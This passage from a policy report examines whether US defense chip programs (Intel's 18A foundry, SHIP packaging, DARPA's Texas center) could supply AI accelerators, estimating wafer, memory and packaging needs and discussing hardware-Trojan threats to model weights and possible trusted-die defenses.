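Outside customers matter to DoD because they were supposed to keep the factory modern. Intel reported $293 million in outside foundry revenue for the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier. This figure includes assembly and testing as well as chipmaking, according to the filing quoted in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026). Outside revenue was about 5 percent of the foundry division's $5.8 billion total, and the rest came mainly from Intel's own product divisions.

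Some of the growth probably reflects a change in ownership. Intel sold a majority stake in Altera, its programmable-chip subsidiary, in September 2025, so Altera's purchases from Intel's factories since then would count as outside sales rather than internal ones.

For the third quarter, Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion and $6.3 billion in sales between its divisions. If nearly all those internal sales came from the foundry, outside customers paid it roughly $0.4 billion. This is an estimate, because both figures are rounded and other divisions also sell to each other. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) puts the foundry's operating loss for the quarter at $1.9 billion, down from $2.1 billion the quarter before. By Lapedus's count, the foundry had already lost $28 billion since the start of 2024, so the total is now about $30 billion.

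Intel had expected its first outside customer to tape out a chip on 18A in the first half of 2025. During 2025 Tan considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products and offering outside customers its successor, 14A. Intel's finance chief said in 2026 that Tan had changed his mind after yields improved. If Intel had reserved 18A for its own products, DoD would have spent years preparing contractors for a process with no other outside customers.

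Tan announced an 18A customer on November 18, 2026, without naming it. According to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026), the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that accepts 18A designs. The defense contractors should therefore be able to move their RAMP-C designs to 18A-P. Intel began risk production of 18A-P in June, making small batches to prove the process before mass production.

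| Company | Technology | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | Intel 4, an older process | Named in July 2026; a security processor |
| Socionext | 18A-P | Said in August 2026 that it would develop chips |
| Unnamed | 18A-P | Tan announced a signed deal in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | 18A | Said in February 2024 that it had chosen a design; chip not named |
| Microsoft | Advanced packaging | Named in November 2026; chips for its Azure cloud |
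| Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | 14A | Plan to use the process at their Terafab project |
| Apple | 18A-P | Press reports only |

Stan notes that Intel did not explain how the unnamed customer differs from Socionext, a Japanese designer that had announced its plans three months earlier. Nobody has disclosed the size of the November deal. Microsoft's packaging agreement, which Intel announced on the same day, is a separate contract, according to the Korean news report *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026).

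14A is further off. MarketBeat's *Intel Conference* reports that in early 2026 Tan was aiming for risk production in 2028 and volume production in 2029. Intel has since moved volume production up to 2028, and AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie* gives 2027 for the first product. In October 2026 Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which is close to the finished version customers need to design a product. Blackwood (2026), in *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, notes that Intel's release that month named no new outside customer for large volumes of 14A chips.

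### Accelerators on 18A and 14A

As of November 2026, there was no confirmed data-center AI accelerator on either process among Intel's announced customers and products. A few candidates exist.

The most specific report, from the trade press in October 2025, claimed that Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 AI chip on 18A or 18A-P, which would fit Microsoft's 2024 announcement. ABC Money writes that Intel neither confirmed nor denied the report, and suggests that Microsoft could be the unnamed customer of November 2026. If so, 18A would have its first accelerator from an outside customer. But Microsoft let Intel name it as a packaging customer on the same day, so it would need a reason to keep only the 18A deal secret.

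Nvidia ran test chips under RAMP-C and later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares. The accompanying agreement covers processors that the two companies will develop together for PCs and data centers, but according to Tom's Hardware, it doesn't commit Nvidia to having Intel make any chips.

The Terafab project is a more serious possibility for 14A because one of its partners, xAI, develops frontier AI models. Mujtaba (2026), in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business*, reports that Tan confirmed the partnership on an investor call. The partners have said which process they want to use, but that is a much weaker commitment than ordering a particular accelerator in a known quantity.

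Intel also designs accelerators, including the GPU D-series, a data-center chip it plans to sell for inference (running trained models). Its third-quarter release doesn't give the process for this chip. The data-center products Intel has publicly assigned to its newest processes are server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. It plans to start making Diamond Rapids on 18A-P in 2027 and to follow it with Coral Rapids on 14A in 2028.

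Intel's first orders from outside customers may also be for CPUs. An industry analyst told CNBC that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough capacity at TSMC for their own CPUs, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Such orders would benefit DoD by helping to fill Intel's factories, but they would not give AI developers a US-made accelerator.

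### Depending on one company

The first argument for Intel is that it is US-owned. Intel calls itself the only US company that researches, develops and manufactures leading-edge chips. TSMC and Samsung also build factories in the United States, but their headquarters and most of their engineers are abroad, where another government could pressure them. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit someone at Intel, but it would find it much harder to get Intel's managers to cooperate. Managers' cooperation is the most dangerous case for a customer that relies on factory records.

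Intel also solves DoD's volume problem better than IBM or GlobalFoundries could. It makes its own processors on the same 18A production line, so the line can stay open without military orders or outside customers. In the third quarter of 2026, the foundry's revenue, nearly all of it internal, was more than twice the Secure Enclave award. DoD gets to use a process several generations ahead of the 12 nm line at Malta for a small fraction of the cost of a new factory.

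DoD has relied on one company before, and that company, IBM, left the business because its chip unit lost money. Intel's foundry is losing far more. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it failed to win a significant outside customer. Work on 14A has since sped up, which reduces the risk, but whether to continue was a commercial decision that DoD could not have made for Intel. If Intel had stopped at 18A, Secure Enclave's technology would have begun to fall behind, as the trusted foundry's did.

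An accident can also disrupt a single supplier, and even a short closure can be expensive. *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes an explosion in October 2026 that closed Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, for about two weeks. Intel expected to lose about $300 million in revenue in the fourth quarter, almost all of it from server processors made on an older process, and possibly a similar amount in the following quarter. The accident did not involve 18A.

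The same report says a shortage of substrates, the bases that chips sit on in a package, was limiting Intel's advanced packaging. Intel could make the wafers and still be unable to deliver finished server processors. *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend about $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and significantly more in 2027, to catch up with demand.

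In a shortage, Intel would have to decide whose chips to make first. It earns high margins on server processors and can't make enough of them. DoD has legal powers to put defense orders first, and its volumes are small enough that this would barely affect Intel's other production. But an order for hundreds of thousands of accelerators would compete for capacity with Intel's best-selling products. Intel might also be reluctant to expand for such an order without a firm contract, since Tan has said the foundry will add capacity only when outside customers have committed to using it.

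Nvidia and Microsoft have a further reason to hesitate, because they design chips that compete with Intel's and a foundry sees its customers' layouts before the products go on sale. TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own, so its customers face less of this risk. Intel can limit the risk by keeping the foundry's data away from its product designers, but an outside company would have to rely partly on trust that those barriers work.

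A second supplier would protect DoD against most of these problems, but only if DoD prepared one in advance. A layout for 18A won't work at another foundry. Engineers would have to replace the licensed blocks, rearrange the circuit for different transistors and wires, and repeat the tests. For a large processor, this can easily take more than a year. Because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, they would also have to make room for power wiring on the front if the other foundry's process put it there. If an accelerator will be out of date in a few years, a second version started after Intel failed to deliver would probably arrive too late to be useful. DoD could pay to develop two versions of its most important chips from the start.

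## SHIP and domestic advanced packaging

Turning a finished 18A wafer into accelerators takes several more steps, including cutting it into dies and joining the processor dies to stacks of memory. *Warfighter Advantage*, a National Defense University study (Achilleiou, Beltz et al., 2025), notes that American chip companies moved most packaging work abroad over several decades. In 2019, a year before RAMP, DoD began paying to bring some of it back through the State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP) program. Heterogeneous integration means joining dies of different kinds, often from different factories, in one package.

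### Intel's half and Qorvo's half

Intel leads the digital half of SHIP, and Qorvo, a maker of radio chips, leads the radio-frequency half. I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted* describes a four-phase plan. Phase 1 was mostly planning and feasibility work. Phase 2, from October 2020, paid for actual devices and reportedly cost $172.7 million. That figure probably covers both companies, because it is almost exactly what remains of the $197 million in chip contracts DoD announced that month after subtracting RAMP's $24.5 million. *RF semiconductor packaging contract awarded to Qorvo by U.S. DoD program* (Daigle, 2020) puts Qorvo's contract at up to $75 million, which would leave about $98 million for Intel.

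The United States already made good radio chips from gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, according to Microwave Journal, but it lagged in combining them with digital chips in one module. Qorvo planned three centers in Richardson, Texas, one for design, one for assembly and testing, and one for new technology. 3D InCites reports that the assembly plant would use packaging methods Qorvo already used at high volume overseas. According to Microwave Journal, the Richardson site also held DMEA's Category 1A accreditation for packaging, testing and wafer fabrication when Qorvo won the contract. A custom module could therefore go through those steps without leaving the trusted flow.

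Intel offered DoD its commercial packaging lines in Arizona and Oregon. In 2020, Intel said the SHIP prototypes would combine special-purpose government chips with its own commercially available chips. DoD would share lines that other customers were paying for, as it later would with Intel's 18A process.

Both companies handed their first prototypes to BAE Systems in Falls Church, Virginia, on April 6, 2023. According to NSTXL (2023), which manages the contracts, BAE would be the first defense company to put the devices into a program of record, an established program with its own place in the defense budget. GovConWire (2023) reported that BAE planned to use them in electronic warfare. Intel said its package arrived six quarters early.

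### Inside Intel's first package

Intel's package, MCP-1, turns radio signals into numbers and processes them. Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, in *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, describe three kinds of die inside it:

- an FPGA made on Intel's 10 nm process, with 1.4 million logic elements, 9,020 multipliers, 190 megabits of memory and a four-core Arm processor;
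- a converter die, with four channels that turn analog signals into digital ones and four that do the reverse, at up to 64 billion samples a second;
- a transceiver die, which exchanges data with the rest of the system over as many as 16 links of 32 gigabits a second.

A converter needs at least two samples per second for every hertz of bandwidth, so 64 billion samples a second can cover a band 32 GHz wide. Most radar and communications signals lie within that range. An ordinary receiver first shifts the signal to a lower frequency in several analog stages, each with its own mixers, filters and amplifiers on the circuit board. MCP-1 can digitize the signal as it arrives, and the FPGA can then do the remaining processing.

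Assuming ten bits per sample, four channels generate about 2.6 trillion bits a second. To carry this data, Intel uses its Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), a sliver of silicon less than 75 micrometers thick that contains only wiring. The manufacturer builds up most of the package substrate, cuts a cavity in it and glues the bridge inside. It then adds the last layers of insulation and metal over the bridge, with fine vertical connections above it and coarse ones elsewhere. A machine presses the dies into place with heat, and epoxy fills the gaps underneath.

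The wires on the bridge are 2 micrometers wide, with gaps of 2 micrometers between them. One millimeter of die edge therefore has room for

1,000 / (2 + 2) = 250 wires

in each layer. Two of the bridge's four metal layers carry signals, and the other two are electrical grounds. The bumps that connect the dies to the bridge are 55 micrometers apart. The rest of the package keeps its ordinary, coarser wiring, which makes the method cheaper than putting a large piece of silicon under all the dies.

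Dies from different companies also need a common set of signals. Intel's Advanced Interface Bus (AIB) defines a wide parallel link with simple timing. Intel's *Agilex™ 9 SoC FPGA Direct RF-Series* notes that an industry group has published AIB as a standard. Outside companies supplied converter designs that fit the interface. A defense contractor could replace the FPGA with a custom chip and keep the dies around it.

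Poonjolai and colleagues claim savings of 8 to 10 times in size, weight and power over separate components, but their conclusion gives "up to 8x". Intel claimed in its announcement an advantage of up to 10 times over any other product on the market. Neither account gives measurements for the equipment compared, so it isn't clear how the gain divides among size, weight and power. The exact factor is a marketing figure, but a large saving is plausible because the package removes whole stages of analog parts.

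### From prototype to weapon

DoD expected adoption to be difficult. NSTXL's *DoW Rapidly Transitioning Microelectronic Technology into Field through STAMP* (2022) describes a pilot project that gave defense contractors early access to MCP-1 and its successor, MCP-2. SHIP was developing four such packages in all, according to NSTXL's *Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging (STAMP)*.

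In April 2024, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it would build MCP-2 into a system that detects and identifies threats for the Navy's MH-60R helicopter. It allowed 18 months for integration, until around October 2025. In the meantime, it tested the package on a small drone at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground. That September, Lockheed Martin reported that the equipment had detected, identified and located real transmitters. The flight is the best public evidence that a SHIP package works outside a laboratory, but afterwards the company was still looking for programs of record to adopt the package.

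No company had publicly named a fielded system with a SHIP package by November 2026. One could exist without having been disclosed, because much electronic warfare equipment is classified.

The packages have done better as catalog products. Altera, Intel's former subsidiary, now sells them. In June 2026 Altera said customers could order defense circuit boards from Mercury Systems and VadaTech with a related package, the AGRM027. Altera's newest package, the AGRW039, uses a chip from Intel's US factories. Altera also calls the package MCP4, presumably because it is the fourth in the SHIP series. Engineering samples were available in June, and Altera scheduled production for the third quarter. The package is currently meant for ground stations and ships. According to Mynavi News' *Altera、Agilex 9 Direct RFシリーズに「AGRW039」を追加* (2026), Altera was still evaluating the package's resistance to electromagnetic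 pulses, among other things, before offering it for aircraft and satellites.

DoD paid for prototypes and got a product line that a company maintains for several customers. It rarely got that from the trusted foundry. Because the packages are catalog parts, they are also exempt from the requirement to use accredited suppliers.

### How far the package is from an accelerator's

MCP-1 has no high-bandwidth memory. Intel built another package, only to test reliability, that was closer to an accelerator. It had a large processor-sized die, four smaller dies and two memory stacks, joined by eight bridges. The table compares both packages with Nvidia's Rubin, a current data-center GPU. The memory figures assume 1,024 data wires per stack for the test package and 2,048 for Rubin, as the memory standards of their generations specify.

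| | MCP-1 | Intel's test package | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dies | One FPGA, area not published | One of 825 mm² | Two of roughly 800 mm² |
| Memory stacks | None | 2 | 8 |
| Data wires to memory | None | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Power | Not published | Does not compute | Around 2 kilowatts |

The bridge's wiring would be dense enough for Rubin's memory. At 250 wires per millimeter, one stack would need about 8 millimeters of die edge on a single layer of the bridge, or 4 on two layers. A stack is roughly 11 millimeters wide, which leaves some room for control signals.

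Some of the reliability work also applies. Poonjolai and colleagues put 240 test packages through each of four stresses, including 1,500 temperature cycles between −55 and 125 °C, and none failed. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2 percent. The packages contained simple loops of wire for detecting broken connections. They didn't have to deliver the 2,500 amperes that a working accelerator draws at 2 kilowatts and 0.8 volts, or remove the heat it produces.

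Much of the rest of SHIP has little use in a data center. Intel developed an automated tester for radio signals up to 40 GHz, and Qorvo's half concerns radio modules. AI developers would gain more from Intel's experience with large commercial packages, such as those it has agreed to produce for Microsoft's cloud chips, than from anything it built for DoD. It is a separate question whether Intel has enough packaging capacity and whether anyone can supply the memory.

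### A trusted die beside an untrusted one

SHIP's most interesting idea for security is combining dies from factories DoD trusts with dies from factories it doesn't in one package. For example, a developer could add a small die from GlobalFoundries' accredited plant in Malta to an accelerator from an untrusted foundry. Poonjolai and colleagues list protection of secrets and resistance to data theft among the benefits, but report no experiment on either.

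The small die can store the long-term encryption keys and withhold the weights until it has checked the accelerator's firmware. If it also decrypts the weights before passing them on, the accelerator never receives the key. A Trojan in the accelerator then can't steal a key that would unlock other models or copies.

But the Trojan can still read the weights while the processor computes with them, even if they are stored encrypted in memory, because the processor receives them decrypted. The trusted die would also have to decrypt every read. An accelerator like Rubin reads memory at about 20 terabytes a second. A common type of encryption engine handles 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 16 gigabytes a second at 1 GHz, so the die would need about 1,250 engines. It would also need 16,384 data wires to the memory and as many again to the processor, so it would no longer be small.

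The trusted die could try to disguise the weights before the processor uses them. Let *W* be a table of weights, *X* the data the model is working on and *R* a table of random numbers. The trusted die gives the processor *W* + *R*, and the processor computes

(*W* + *R*)*X* = *WX* + *RX*

To recover the right answer, *WX*, the trusted die has to subtract *RX*. Calculating *RX* takes as much work as calculating *WX*, so the trusted die might as well calculate *WX* itself. A simpler *R* would take less work but would hide less.

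It is much cheaper to check that the processor's answers are correct. Suppose the processor multiplies two square tables, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The trusted die picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes a trillion individual products, while the test takes about 300 million. The test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so 20 independent tests would miss fewer than one wrong answer in a million. Accelerators round their results, so the die would have to tolerate small differences, and a Trojan might hide changes within that tolerance. The test could catch sabotage but not a Trojan that copies the weights while computing correctly.

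The remaining defense is to control what leaves the package. If every outside connection passes through the trusted die, the die can block unauthorized destinations and limit how much data goes out. A Trojan could still hide stolen data in the model's answers, for example by choosing between two equally good words. At one hidden bit per word and 1,000 words a second, one accelerator would take about 250 years to leak a one-terabyte model. Ten thousand accelerators, each leaking a different part, could finish in about nine days if the thief could read every answer. If the thief saw only one answer in a thousand, the leak would take about 25 years.

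This limit works for a link that carries only text. Accelerators that share one model also exchange intermediate results at terabytes a second, and a monitor can't easily tell these results from stolen weights. But this traffic normally stays inside the data center, so the developer could put the limit on the data center's external connection and use a separate trusted chip there. Adding the trusted die to every package would mainly protect keys and firmware.

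### New places to tamper

Packaging also gives an attacker more opportunities because it involves additional suppliers, each with staff and computers that an intelligence service could target. MCP-1 used converter designs from outside companies. In July 2024 DoD awarded BAE a $22 million contract for new chiplets in a follow-on project to SHIP. BAE named two European subcontractors, Extoll GmbH and Comcores ApS (BAE Systems 2024). There is no sign that either is untrustworthy.

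An accelerator's memory stacks are attractive targets because all data entering or leaving a stack passes through the logic die at its bottom. Somebody at the memory company could alter that die, or a packaging worker could swap the stack for a modified one. The bridge is another target. It normally contains only wires, but someone could replace it with one containing transistors that record the traffic, and the replacement would be hidden in the substrate under the processor. Neither part has its own network connection, so the attacker would also need a way to get the data out, such as altered firmware or an accomplice who retrieves the part later.

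If the processor encrypts data before it crosses the bridge, an altered bridge or memory stack receives only scrambled data, though this does nothing against a Trojan in the processor itself. *Agilex 2X FPGA portfolio supports PCIe 7.0 and QuartusIQ AI design tool* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that Altera's next series of FPGAs will include such encryption, along with a hardware root of trust, a protected block that checks firmware and proves the chip's identity. Similar identity checks between dies could expose a substitute that lacks the right secret key, but not a genuine die altered at the factory.

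Packages are also easier to inspect than chips. Bumps 55 micrometers apart are more than a thousand times coarser than the finest wires on a processor, so an X-ray can show an extra die or an unexpected connection without destroying the package. However, a substitute die with the same outline and bumps would probably pass inspection.

Coleman's panel rated the tampering risk in packaging as high, and the RAMP trials did not cover it. Under SHIP, DoD and Intel began analyzing threats and gaps in design, assembly, testing and logistics. Poonjolai and colleagues describe the aims of this analysis but give no results.

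### DARPA's packaging center in Texas

EMIB places dies side by side. DARPA also wants to stack them, including dies made of different materials. Its Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing (NGMM) program is paying for a center at the University of Texas at Austin, run by the university's Texas Institute for Electronics, to develop the methods and make stacked dies in small quantities.

LaPedus, in *DARPA Selects UT For 3D Packaging R&D Center*, puts DARPA's award to the University of Texas at $840 million. Tom's Hardware attributes $1.4 billion to DoD, but that total probably includes state money. Texas gave the university $440 million for a chip research center, according to HPPR's *Texas' bite of the microchip industry is growing thanks to public grants* (2026). Added to DARPA's award, that makes $1.28 billion.

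The center's main technique is hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder. The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps can. At a spacing of 10 micrometers, a square millimeter holds 10,000 connections, compared with about 330 at EMIB's 55 micrometers. A trusted die stacked on a processor could therefore monitor many more signals than one beside it.

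DARPA awarded the first phase in July 2024. *NGMM Program Update and Accomplishments* (Holmes, 2025) reports that by about October 2025 the center's engineers had bonded silicon dies to silicon wafers and measured a first yield, but it doesn't give the figure. The center had finished the main construction at one site and begun installing equipment at a second, the manufacturing plant. The cleanroom renovation and key equipment were due to be ready by January 2026. The center had also released a first set of design rules and planned a version with automatic checks of stacked layouts for March 2026.

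On that schedule, the center is now in the last months of its first phase, which runs to January 2027 and should end with an initial working process. Customers' prototypes and a qualified process are planned for the second phase, from February 2027 to July 2029.

DARPA chose three types of device to guide the work: a radio antenna array, an infrared image sensor and a compact power converter. It hopes for large gains in each, such as ten times the transmitted power from the antenna. None of them resembles an AI accelerator. Holmes describes the planned factory as "low-volume/high-mix", which suits DoD's orders.

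The center could simplify custody because it would finish a stacked device in one place instead of sending it between companies. It also plans to comply with US arms-export rules. But it will serve universities, startups and defense contractors in the same facility, so it will have to keep their designs apart.

DARPA expects the center to support itself after about five years of federal money. Packaging equipment costs less than a leading-edge fab, which improves its chances of doing so, but the center will probably need either commercial customers with larger orders or a continuing subsidy.

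## Could these routes supply accelerators in frontier quantities?

DARPA's planned factory in Texas will make many designs in small numbers, as most of DoD's suppliers do. Whether that is enough depends on what the chips are for. A company needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators to train frontier AI models, but it could do a lot with 10,000 at a single secure inference site. It could also keep buying ordinary accelerators and put a small trusted chip beside each one to hold keys and check firmware, in which case it would need no trusted accelerators.

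### How many accelerators the industry uses

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates sales of each type of AI chip from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its figures add up to about 7.7 million chips in the first three quarters of 2025. A later dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components, has lower numbers for Amazon's Trainium2, which would reduce the total to about 7.0 million. These totals imply that the industry was shipping 9 to 10 million chips a year.

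These numbers are rough. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, while the model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales gives 2.54 million. The count also mixes very different products, so a Google TPU v5e, which draws 225 watts, counts as much as an Nvidia B300, which draws 1,400.

Shipments have since grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total computing power of all AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 at more than 15 million H100s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing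 by a factor of about 2.5 per year.

Data-center power gives another measure of demand. A site draws roughly twice as much as its AI chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because of overheads in the servers, the cluster and the building. A one-gigawatt site therefore has enough power for

1,000,000,000 / (2 × 1,400) ≈ 357,000

At around 2 kilowatts per accelerator, 250,000 Rubins would draw about 500 megawatts. The largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch put its power capacity at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, enough for some 338,000 B300s.

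Epoch AI finds that the top frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but OpenAI tripled its data-center power in 2024 and again in 2025. A supplier that met all the needs of a customer growing that fast would meet only a third of them the next year if its output stayed the same.

One million accelerators a year is a reasonable threshold for a frontier supplier. That is about a tenth of what the industry shipped in 2025, and enough to fill three sites the size of Colossus 2.

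### From accelerators to wafers

A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimeters. An accelerator like the B300 or Rubin has two such dies, so a wafer with no defective dies would supply about 32 accelerators, and a million accelerators would need about 31,000 wafers.

Real wafers have defects. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, with larger dies at the lower end. At an assumed 60 percent, a million accelerators need

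1,000,000 / (32 × 0.6) ≈ 52,000

wafers. The range of yields gives 37,000 to 62,500. The formula assumes that the maker tests the dies first and packages only the good ones. If it paired them blindly, both would be good only 36 percent of the time, and it would need about 87,000 wafers.

Actual consumption supports the estimate. Epoch reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10 percent of TSMC's combined 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025, or roughly 340,000 wafers. They shipped around 8.5 million chips that year, so they used about 40,000 wafers per million chips. The estimate should be somewhat higher than this because many of those chips have only one large die.

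The table compares a million accelerators with a secure site of 10,000. It uses Epoch's figures for the B300's price, power and memory, and a memory price of $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch's range.

| | 10,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 60% yield | 520 | 52,000 |
| Memory stacks | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Cost of memory | $43 million | $4.3 billion |
| Purchase price | $430 million | $43 billion |
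| Site power | 28 megawatts | 2.8 gigawatts |

The secure site would need only 21 carriers of 25 wafers, about half a day's output for a plant that makes 30,000 wafers a month.

### What the US plants could make

Making a million accelerators a year would take 4,300 wafers a month. Radack and colleagues gave 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month as typical for a leading-edge plant, so the accelerators would use 7 to 14 percent of one plant's output. A company that already had such a plant in the United States could make the processor dies for a frontier developer without building another plant.

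Intel has a plant for 18A but doesn't report how many 18A wafers it makes. Yield is a bigger uncertainty. Few full-size dies would be free of defects at the yields estimated earlier, but designers could build each accelerator from eight dies of 200 square millimeters. About 306 would fit on a wafer, and at a 49 percent yield, 150 would be good. A million accelerators would then need about 53,000 wafers, almost the same as before. The links between the dies would take up some extra area, so the true number would be a little higher.

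GlobalFoundries has enough wafer capacity at Malta, but on an older process. In 2024 the company said its expansion plans would triple the site's capacity to a million wafers a year. That implies a capacity of about 330,000 a year at the time, across all processes and customers. The number of wafers that went through the trusted flow is not public.

The strongest US source of accelerator dies came from outside the DoD programs. TSMC is building factories in Phoenix, Arizona, with up to $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act grants, and said in 2020 that the first would have a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. At 60 percent yield, 240,000 wafers a year would hold enough working dies for 4.6 million two-die accelerators. Accelerators will get only part of that capacity, because the factory has other customers, including Apple. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Arizona for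 Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators.

Adding US capacity would take years because every leading-edge plant needs extreme ultraviolet lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these tools, and Achilleiou and colleagues report that it makes fewer than 60 a year for the whole world.

### What still goes abroad

When Nvidia and TSMC presented that wafer, TSMC had no US plant that could package its dies. They still had to go to Taiwan, where TSMC would join them to memory stacks made mostly in South Korea. Micron, the only American company among the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, has also made it mainly in Asia. The package substrates come largely from Japan and Taiwan. Epoch assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before a finished accelerator ships, so American-made dies spend much of their production time overseas.

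Companies have announced plants to fill these gaps. Amkor, a packaging company, is building one in Peoria, Arizona, and expects production to begin in early 2028. TSMC also plans packaging plants in Arizona. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, plans to start packaging HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana, in the second half of 2028, but the memory dies will be made elsewhere.

Until such plants are running, a blockade of Taiwan would cut off finished accelerators even if Arizona kept making wafers. Guarding against tampering would also require securing the Taiwanese packaging lines and the flights in both directions. Coleman's panel rated packaging as a much higher risk than the wafer factory, so moving only wafer production to Arizona leaves the riskier step in Taiwan.

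Moving production to the United States need not make accelerators much more expensive. The National Academies put the extra cost of making chips there at 20 to 30 percent. Epoch estimates that processor dies made up $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four big designers spent on components in 2025. If only the dies cost 20 to 30 percent more, total component spending would rise by 3 or 4 percent.

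### Memory and packaging capacity

HBM accounted for $31.5 billion of that $52.1 billion, or 60 percent, and was the hardest part to get. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers consumed about 97 percent of the world's supply. That December, a Micron executive described "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

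A million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each would have used about 12 percent of the HBM sold in 2025. Nobody had that much to spare, so a new buyer would have had to outbid Nvidia or wait for new factories. None of the programs has given DoD a supplier of HBM. Even if Intel made the processor dies in Arizona and packaged them in the United States, the memory would still come from the same three companies. The secure site is much easier to supply, because its 10,000 accelerators would need only about 0.1 percent of the HBM sold in 2025.

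Packaging was the worst bottleneck earlier. TSMC usually packages accelerators with CoWoS, a method that mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a wafer-sized layer of wiring and then cuts the assembly into separate packages. Two processor dies of 800 square millimeters each and eight memory stacks, each 11 millimeters square, cover about 2,570 square millimeters. Roughly 14 such packages fit on a wafer, so a million accelerators need about 71,000 packaging wafers.

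The four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly, and the designers' share fell to 84 percent by the end of the year. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expects 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. At that rate, TSMC could package a million accelerators in about three weeks.

A US supplier would need about 6,000 packaging wafers a month, or equivalent capacity with another method, to do the same over a year. Intel's EMIB doesn't need the large wiring layer, and Intel already sells packaging to outside customers. It hasn't published how many accelerator-sized packages it can finish in a year. Its shortage of substrates suggests it has little capacity to spare, and SHIP's prototypes can't be used to estimate production volume.

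### Comparing the money

The ten-year GlobalFoundries contract allows DoD to spend at most $310 million a year on average. Nvidia's data-center business takes in that much in about eight hours. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89.0 billion, or $978 million a day, for the quarter ended July 26, 2026.

The comparison shows why a foundry would put Nvidia first, but it understates what DoD could buy, because Nvidia's customers pay several times what the chips cost to make. Epoch estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $33,000 to $42,000. It also estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500. At that price, $310 million would buy about 17,700 wafers, enough dies for about 340,000 accelerators. DoD could afford the silicon for a site the size of Colossus 2 if a trusted foundry made it at commercial prices. It would still have to pay for the chip design,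 memory, packaging, servers and building.

Secure Enclave's $3 billion would buy about 70,000 B300s at Epoch's average price of $43,000. That is seven times what the small secure site needs, but only about a fifth of what would fit in Colossus 2.

### Moving a design to another factory

A chip layout made for TSMC won't work at Intel. Only Nvidia could adapt its accelerators, because only Nvidia has the full design. DoD could pay Nvidia to do this or, in an emergency, try to compel it, but it can't give the job to a defense contractor.

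Designing a large processor at the newest nodes is estimated to cost several hundred million dollars. If moving an accelerator to a second process costs $500 million, a run of a million accelerators adds only $500 to the cost of each, which is small for a product that sells for $43,000. A run of 10,000 adds $50,000 each, which more than doubles the price. This makes it hard for a small site to justify its own chip, even though it can easily get enough wafers.

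Delay is a problem even for buyers who can afford the cost. For leading accelerators since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Individual chip performance has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A version that arrives two years after the original has therefore lost about half of its useful life at the frontier, and it competes with chips about 2.5 times as fast. Developing both versions in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires committing the money before anyone knows whether the original will sell.

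The amount of software work depends on whether the chip is a port or a new design. A port keeps the same instructions, so programs written for Nvidia's CUDA platform would still run after some retuning. A new accelerator needs its own compiler, mathematical libraries and communication software, and the developer has to adapt its models to them. Google and Amazon have shown that this is possible, but they have large engineering teams and use the chips in very large numbers. A secure inference site needs less software work because it runs only a few finished models and doesn't have to support researchers' experiments.

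### What an accelerator would lose at 12 nm

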